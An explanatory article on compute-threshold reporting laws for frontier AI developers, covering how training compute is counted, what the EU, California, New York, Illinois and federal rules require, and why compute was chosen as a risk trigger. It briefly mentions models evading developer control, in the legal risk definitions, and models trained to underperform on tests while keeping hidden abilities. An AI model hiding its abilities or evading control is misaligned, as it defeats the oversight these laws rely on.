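# Compute-threshold reporting rules for frontier AI developers, and why they reach only a few large firms

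## What a compute-threshold reporting rule is

A compute-threshold reporting rule is a law that requires an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to disclose safety information once it has trained a model with more than a set amount of computation. Lawmakers usually set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros. The European Union and California have such rules in force, and New York and Illinois have enacted laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. A covered developer typically has to publish its plan for handling catastrophic risks and a document about each new model it releases, and notify a government office of serious incidents.

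The US laws define "catastrophic" risk fairly narrowly. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes everyday complaints about AI, such as biased hiring tools or copied artwork.

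The rules reach few firms, as their supporters intend. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the federal bill, praised it for covering only a "handful of companies" and leaving startups alone.

### Training, operations and totals

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. For a language model, a computer takes a passage of text, uses the current weights to predict the next fragment of a word, compares the prediction with the actual fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers call this long main run pre-training. In post-training, which follows and usually takes far less computation, the developer fine-tunes the model on selected examples or uses reinforcement learning,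 which rewards good answers.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers count floating-point operations, or FLOP, because computers mostly hold the numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation (some digits plus an exponent). The US laws count integer operations too, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to whole-number arithmetic.

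That total is easy to confuse with a speed, because engineers rate chips in FLOP per second and the abbreviations look almost the same. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from a George Washington University law journal, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP per second the car's speed.

Some round numbers help here. A chip that keeps up 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips working together would need about 116 days, and a hundred thousand would need less than 12. The total is the same in every case, and the resulting model would be much the same as well, since the computers have done the same sums on the same data. A legal limit on speed would therefore describe the data centre, while a limit on the total describes the model,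 and a developer cannot slip under it by training slowly. (The 2023 federal order did contain a speed test as well, for large computing clusters.)

The threshold does not count inference compute, which is the computation used when customers run the finished model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that for a widely used model, inference compute can total several orders of magnitude more than training compute.

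### Four steps from a training run to a report

The laws differ in wording, but nearly all of them work through the same sequence.

1. The developer counts its training compute. No official reads a meter in the data centre, so the law depends in the first place on the developer's own arithmetic. The US state laws add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run.
2. The developer compares the count with the line. In the US laws, a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) above 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and whoever trained it is a frontier developer. A specialised weather model could pass 10^26 and still fall outside. A firm becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, before it has a finished model to report on.
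3. In some laws the developer then faces a money test. California's asks whether the firm had more than 500 million dollars in annual gross revenue. If so, the firm is a large frontier developer and owes more.
4. The developer reports, partly to the public and partly to a government office. Frontier AI frameworks, which set out how a firm assesses and limits catastrophic risk, go on the firm's own website, and so do the transparency reports that accompany new models. Reports of critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that injures someone, go to the office.

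To see how the steps combine, suppose a firm has trained one foundation model with 3 × 10^26 operations, earned $200 million last year, and spent $2 billion on AI development over the past three years. In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. The federal FRONTIER Act bill measures spending as well as revenue, so under that bill the firm would count as large and would need both a framework and a yearly audit. If the firm had used only 5 × 10^25 operations to train its model, it would have no obligations under any of the US laws. But if it offered that smaller model in Europe, the EU's AI Act would still presume that the model carries systemic risk, the act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models.

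*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the threshold as a filter that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Crossing it does not establish that a model is dangerous, and the closer look relies on other tools, such as tests of what the model can do.

### How reporting differs from licensing, approval and liability

Under a pure reporting rule, a developer can train and release a model without permission, but must tell the public or the government certain things along the way. A licensing rule would require the firm to hold a permit before doing this work, as a bank does. A pre-release approval rule would apply to each model rather than to the firm, so a new model, like a new medicine, would have to wait for an official decision. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court makes the firm that caused it pay.

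The same compute threshold can trigger any of these, so the number alone is a poor guide to how strict a law is. For example, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers above a compute threshold to put their models through a Department of Energy testing programme before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

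Real laws also blur the categories somewhat. Illinois requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework as well as publish it. This goes beyond disclosure because a firm that ignores its own framework breaks the law. As the text reads, though, a developer could write a lenient framework, follow it fully, and release a model that a cautious regulator would have stopped. The EU act goes further by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, whether or not they have promised to.

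The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That ban would have set a standard of conduct, which the state could have enforced even against a developer that met every reporting requirement. Later amendments rewrote the act to follow California's law, which has no such ban.

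The proposed FRONTIER Act also goes beyond reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. This power resembles a product recall more than a licence, because a developer would need no permission to begin and the government would have to justify stopping it. The bill would create licences only for the outside organisations that check the largest developers.

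These laws fine developers for failing to do what the statute requires, whether or not a model has hurt anyone. California's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars per violation. A developer that files every report on time can still face an ordinary lawsuit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that in such a case, courts could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

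In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that governments know too little to write good detailed rules and that firms hold most of the expertise, so a law like California's makes firms produce evidence that later laws can use. Both arguments present reporting as a first stage and are weaker as a case for stopping there. *Trust but Verify* accepts this and expects California to need better ways to check what firms claim.

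### The main regimes

President Biden introduced the first compute threshold in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Between those dates, the EU adopted its AI Act, and California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, introduced SB 53 in 2025 without the compulsory shutdown switch and annual outside audits, and Newsom signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026, using what the firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier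 AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template", but restored the outside audits. Later that month, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. They had earlier released a much broader draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) discusses.

| Regime | Date | Threshold | Second test | Who receives the reports | Status in December 2026 |
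|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Signed 30 October 2023 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Department of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Adopted 13 June 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | None; the European Commission can also designate models below the line | European Commission, through its AI Office | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
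| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million annual revenue, for the heavier duties | The public; Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amendments signed 27 March 2026 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million annual revenue, for the heavier duties | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
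| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million annual revenue, for the heavier duties | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; a higher tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | The public; a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Pending in the House; not law |

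Only the EU act and SB 53 are binding today. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives the start date for New York's law and reports that a new state office will have power to write more detailed rules. Illinois's law has the same start date as New York's, and its first compulsory audits come a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

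The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced but had taken no further step by early September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one cosponsor, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

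If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would also change the state rows of the table. It would bar states from imposing their own new duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. A White House executive order of 11 December 2025 also directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the three statutes remain in force unless a court or Congress displaces them.

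## How training compute is counted

A developer can estimate its training compute by calculating how much arithmetic the model needed, based on its size and the amount of text it learned from, or by calculating how much arithmetic the chips performed. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU AI Act give a formula for each method and let developers choose. The enacted text of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines the threshold without naming a method.

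### Estimating from the model

For most large language models the calculation takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are roughly its weights. Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text, and a developer that trains on the same text twice counts the tokens twice.

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs on each weight for each token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how much a change in the weight would change the error, so that training can adjust the weight to reduce it. It also passes the error back to the previous layer, so that training can adjust the weights there. Each of these calculations takes a multiplication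 and an addition, so the backward pass takes four operations and the total is six.

The research group Epoch AI derives the formula in the same way in *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, confirms it with the case of frozen weights, which training leaves unchanged. A frozen weight requires four operations per token instead of six because the computer doesn't have to calculate an adjustment for it.

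The formula ignores some minor steps, such as rescaling the numbers between layers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of counting principles from an association of large AI developers, accepts shortcuts that together change the total by less than 5%. A larger error can arise because chips often multiply and add in a single instruction. Epoch AI counts this as two operations, as chip makers do when they advertise speeds, and a developer that counted it as one would halve its total. SB 53 refers only to "integer or floating-point operations", which doesn't settle whether the instruction counts as one or two.

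Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only 38% of the American threshold of 10^26. To cross the American threshold, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

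The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models. In these, the developer divides parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

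6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one when only the parameters used on each token are counted. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines define the formula in terms of a model's total parameters, but only for "dense" models, in which every weight is used on every token. Anyone who copies the formula without that qualification will wrongly place DeepSeek-V3 above the EU threshold.

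### Estimating from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve, which is below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at 30% to 50%, and Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20% to 60%.

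In one of the Commission's examples, a developer reported using 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and calculates a total of about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The Frontier Model Forum describes a cruder version that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves utilisation out. At typical utilisation this overstates the total by a factor of two or three, so it is mainly useful for showing that a run is well below a threshold.

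The two methods can be used to check each other. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months a large run usually takes.

The hardware method works for any training technique and needs no correction for inactive experts. But it counts all computation together, so a developer can't easily subtract work that the rules exclude. It also misses computation on other firms' machines, for example when a developer pays to use a rival's model. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two), but the Commission decided that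 one figure was enough.

### What goes into the total

Which work is counted matters more than which formula is used. The rules all count the main training run, but for much of the other work they differ or don't specify whether it counts.

| Item | California (SB 53) | EU guidelines | Industry forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | No explicit rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, under a general rule about changes to the weights | No explicit rule |
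| Synthetic data (training data that a model generated) | No explicit rule | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | No explicit rule |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the new one | No explicit rule | Does not count | No explicit rule |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | No explicit rule | Does not count | Does not count |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts; the text makes no distinction | Counts in full | Counts in full |
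| Repeating calculations to save memory | No explicit rule | Does not count | Does not count |

Fine-tuning may add very little to a model's training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of the main run. Reinforcement learning can add much more. They estimate that post-training took roughly 20% of the total compute for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason step by step, though they warn against generalising from a single case.

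Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute partly because the model has to produce many attempts before it can learn from them, and producing them may take far more compute than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, so a count that left out the attempts would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the attempts because they depend on the model's current state and are of little use for training anything else. Under the Commission's annex on counting, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This seems to include the attempts, although the annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name. The annex does exempt the training of reward models, the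 separate models that score the attempts.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it. If a model of the same size generated all the data and the developer kept every sample, generation would add about a third to the compute used for training on it. But developers often keep only the best samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, keeps ten, and has to count the compute for generating all 100. With models of equal size, generating the 100 would take more than three times as much compute as training on the ten.

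Erben and colleagues had advised against counting most synthetic data. Developers can reuse it to train other models, and an auditor can rarely tell which model produced it. But the Commission followed a recital of the AI Act (an explanatory note that guides the Act's interpretation) that lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission exempts public data, so a developer could lower its total by publishing what it generated, although that would also give the data to competitors. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime counts inference that doesn't produce training data.

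In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The Commission leaves the teacher's own training out of the student's total, though the compute used to generate the outputs should still count, as synthetic data, if the developer keeps them private. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that such narrow accounting invites abuse, and notes that DeepSeek's widely quoted cost figure for V3 left out the training of R1, which served as a teacher. That is a fair criticism of the cost figure, but the omission matters less for the EU threshold. R1 would have needed about 6.7 × 10^24 operations of its own, twice V3's main run, for the two models together to reach 10^25.

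A developer can also build a model by combining the weights of several others. Suppose it trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25, because the combination is unlikely to be ten times as capable. The Commission counts the compute used to train all ten, which gives 10^26.

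Casper and colleagues would most like to reverse the rules on failed runs. Developers train many trial models, and sometimes train several full candidates and release the best. The Frontier Model Forum excludes the rejected versions because the final model contains nothing from them, and the Commission excludes experiments whose results informed only the researchers. Casper and colleagues reply that the rejected candidates were integral to producing the released model. The two sides disagree about the purpose of the count. Including abandoned runs mostly adds noise if the count is meant to indicate what the final model can do, but excluding them makes little sense if it is meant to measure the developer's effort.

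There is more agreement on low-precision arithmetic. Computers can store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, which loses some accuracy but lets a chip work about twice as fast. The Commission and the Forum both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The evidence supports this, at least at higher precisions. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Developers using the hardware method need to use the peak speed for the format they trained in, because using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would roughly halve the total.

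Counting all operations equally may become harder at very low numerical precision. For experimental models with one-bit weights, Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16, which would reduce the count for a run of 10^26 operations to less than 3 × 10^24. But they derive this factor from energy use, and a discount based on energy seems hard to reconcile with a rule that treats all operations alike.

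### Proposals for tighter accounting

Casper and colleagues argue that a developer should count all the compute it uses on a project, including compute for datasets, teacher models and rejected candidates. Otherwise, they argue, developers will move work into whichever categories the rules exempt, and they think the Forum's principles exempt several.

They would still exempt open models and datasets that a developer downloads for free, because often nobody knows how much computation went into these, and anyone else could start from them too. A firm could exploit this exemption by releasing a half-finished model and then building on it, so that the earlier computation would not count toward its total. To prevent this, they would still count the computation behind anything the same developer released recently, for instance within the previous six months.

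They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that safety work doesn't push a developer towards the threshold. Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions for safety training because it often also makes models more capable. The Commission exempts tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, reasoning that these diagnose a model without improving it. That boundary looks easier to enforce than one based on a developer's motives.

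Casper and colleagues also propose allowing reasonable estimates, but requiring itemised reports that an auditor can check, and having regulators regularly update the thresholds and counting standards. They want separate thresholds for compute and development cost, with either one enough to trigger the rules. A developer could avoid a single threshold by switching between human-written data, which is expensive but needs no compute, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but needs a lot. The money tests in the US laws don't prevent this, because the heavier duties apply only to firms that also meet the compute test.

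### When one firm modifies another's model

Many firms start from another firm's model and train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a firm becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Meta's fine-tuning used less than 3% of that amount. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes firms that exceed this threshold as exceptional.

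The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore cover modest changes to large models but miss extensive changes to small ones.

If the modifying firm doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original carries systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models, which the Commission identifies partly by a lower threshold of 10^23. The substitute can be much stricter than the normal rule. If the original took 5 × 10^26 operations, a firm that knew this could use up to 1.7 × 10^26 before becoming a provider, fifty times as much as a firm that didn't.

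A firm whose changes to a systemic-risk model exceed the compute threshold for modifications takes on the duties for such models, but its technical documentation need cover only the modification. When the original developer does the extra training, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the compute to the existing total. A model that starts below 10^25 can cross that threshold through later updates, so its developer has to keep a running count.

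SB 53 has no equivalent fraction. Its threshold applies to the computing power that a developer has itself used or intends to use, so the law appears not to cover a startup that fine-tunes another firm's frontier model. This is slightly uncertain because the count must include the "original training run" as well as later modifications, and the text doesn't specify whose run that was.

### How large the errors are

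The Commission expects a developer to estimate its total training compute before the main run begins and, if it has to notify, to report the figure to two significant digits. In the developer's best judgement, the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, above it, and still be within the permitted error. Erben and colleagues are not very concerned about errors of this size, because the thresholds distinguish between models that differ tenfold. That seems right for most runs, but it helps little with runs close to the threshold. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

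Outsiders' estimates have much larger errors. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. A "confident" grade requires the developer to have published the key details, or enough for Epoch AI to calculate them with little guesswork. An estimate is "speculative" when even the training time and the number of chips are informed guesses, as with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports about the hardware.

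These ranges are wide compared with the gap between the thresholds. Suppose Epoch AI estimated that a model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. If the estimate were labelled confident, the range would be 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, so the model would almost certainly be above the EU threshold but might be on either side of the American one. If it were labelled speculative, the range would be 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27, and the model might be above or below either threshold.

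When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from test results. It plots the test scores of models with known training compute against that compute, fits a curve, and uses the curve to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It repeats this across many tests to reduce the error. The method assumes that the unknown model learned about as efficiently as the others. If its developer had better training techniques, the model would get the same scores with less compute, and the estimate would be too high.

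Regulators may have little more evidence than outsiders do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking developers' figures. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's two estimates, asking cloud companies for usage records, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. It is unclear whether the AI Act authorizes the Commission to obtain the cloud records. A model may perform unusually well because its developer underreported the compute or because the developer is better at training models.

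## Why training compute was chosen as the trigger

In 2023, policymakers in Washington and Brussels chose training compute as the trigger because developers can count it. A model's danger would be a better trigger, but nobody can measure it before the model exists, and experts often disagree about how dangerous existing models are.

Two works give the fullest defence of this choice. One is by Heim and Koessler (2024), *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. The other is *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter wrote mainly at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. The two aren't independent, since Lennart Heim is an author of both, and both appeared after lawmakers had settled on their numbers. Their case comes down to five premises:

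1. Models trained with more compute perform better.
2. Better performance brings more abilities that could do serious harm.
3. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training it.
4. Outsiders can check the amount without learning the developer's secrets.
5. A high threshold exempts everyone who couldn't afford to cross it.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that compute correlates with risk. Heim and Koessler call this the most important feature of compute and perhaps the most controversial. The AI researcher Sara Hooker disputed it in 2024.

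### From compute to loss

The evidence for premise 1 comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes and comparing the results. The laws describe a model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions, so a lower loss is better. In its simplest form, the law is:

loss ≈ A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, cutting it by 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Small differences in compute therefore change the loss very little. With the same α, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would have a loss only about 1% higher than one trained with 10^26, although the American threshold separates them.

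The law holds for a given training method, and only if the developer increases the model's size and its training text together. Within those limits it has worked well. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that OpenAI fitted a power law to its smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss very accurately. But the law summarises past results, and no theory guarantees that it will continue to hold. A shortage of text could be one obstacle. The same article cites an estimate that language models will have used all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, though synthetic data might delay the shortage.

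### From loss to dangerous abilities

A lower loss means better predictions on average over a great deal of text, but it doesn't show which new tasks a model can do. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 × 10^22 operations, the scores jumped well above chance, the kind of jump researchers call emergence, though nothing in the formula predicts one at that point.

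Some researchers think emergence is mostly a product of how tests are scored. If only exact answers earn credit, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises, while partial credit would show steady progress. Defenders of emergence reply that exact success is often what matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. The reply seems right for a safety law, which is concerned with whether a model's help with a cyberattack works.

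Ability is even more loosely linked to harm than compute is to ability. Heim and Koessler write that harm also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and have the means, whether the model helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Greater ability may even reduce some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, although people may also rely on it more. Because both links are loose, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

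Models' abilities are hard to predict, which makes compute a worse measure of risk but also gives governments a reason to look at the largest models. If a dangerous ability can appear without warning, a model bigger than any before it is a likely place for that to happen. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* uses this reasoning to present a threshold as a way to catch unknown dangerous capabilities in particular.

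### Newer evidence on test results

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between compute and abilities more directly, using scores from about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that the team tested themselves. For each of six tests, the team estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. This ceiling rises with compute along an S-shaped curve and levels off at the top. At 10^24 operations, the ceiling was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

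They then fitted the curve to older models and checked it against models released in the following months. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the same compute produced better results each year. Averaged over all six tests, the curve missed its 98% target by 2.2 points on newer models, compared with 3.6 for a flat ceiling that ignored compute, so knowing the compute clearly helped, though not enormously.

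A ceiling arguably suits a regulator better than an average, because regulators worry about what a developer could achieve with a given amount of compute. Compute is a weaker guide to how any single model will perform. Among models that had not yet been post-trained, Zhang and colleagues often found that one with more compute scored lower than one with less. Most of their data also comes from models whose weights anyone can download, and 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the American threshold. But they also checked GPQA results for closed frontier models with known compute, and a curve of the same shape fitted.

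*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that higher training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance among frontier models. Among smaller models, the developer's skill mattered far more. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same performance, a much wider range than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Compute therefore seems to rank the leading models fairly well and small models badly, which favours putting a threshold near the frontier.

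A developer with a series of smaller models can forecast more about a larger one than a government that receives only the compute figure. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports an attempt to predict how many problems an open research model, Pythia 12B, would solve. The predictions became reliable once they included results from a model trained with at least about 1/300 to 1/100 of Pythia's compute. If the same ratio applied to a model trained with 10^26 operations, its developer would need results from a model trained with at least roughly 3 × 10^23 to 10^24. Large developers usually have such results.

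### Practical advantages

Training compute is also useful to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and amount of text. Heim and Koessler add that developers have good reason to get the figure right, because it determines how many chips they must pay for. Having the figure early lets a law require precautions during training. Security rules that began at release would come too late to stop someone from stealing a half-trained model and misusing it.

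The claim that outsiders can check compute depends largely on cloud companies, which rent out chips and can record how much their customers use without seeing the code or the data. Executive Order 14110 tried to take advantage of this by requiring American cloud providers to report on foreign customers who trained very large models. But a developer that owns its data centres, as Google and Meta do, has no outside provider to keep such records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that regulators still lack technical means of their own, so governments could build a system for outside checking but mostly lack one now.

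Compute is also fairly hard to disguise. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect. But it can't use less compute without making the model worse, unless it also uses better methods. Heim and Koessler regard such improvements in methods as ordinary progress, not evasion. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives a slightly less confident assessment and predicts that some firms will find "creative ways" of counting compute.

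Finally, large training runs are expensive, so a compute threshold exempts small developers without the law having to define a small business. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. Their figures exclude salaries and earlier experiments, and they describe their rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip as optimistic. At that price and 40% utilisation, the larger run would cost about $126 million. Either sum would be too much for a university department or most startups. The exemption protects them less over time, however, because the amount of compute a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

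### The other candidates

Heim and Koessler used their own judgement to rate eleven possible measures on a rough scale from low to high, and they call the result a first pass. Five of the eleven show the main trade-off.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes |
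| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Test results | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Direct estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Compute is the strongest option on these ratings because it has no low rating on any criterion and because a regulator can have the figure before training begins. Test results and direct estimates both rate higher than compute on their link to risk.

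Parameter count is even easier to establish than compute, since anyone with the model can count its weights. But a mixture-of-experts design can multiply the parameters without making the model much more capable, and a developer can remove many parameters after training with little loss of ability. The count also doesn't reflect how much text the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, between the earliest and latest models in their data, the highest score achievable by models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics and from 15% to 52% on a test of broad knowledge. A parameter threshold would have missed all of that improvement. Compute would have reflected the gains from training on more text, but not those from better methods.

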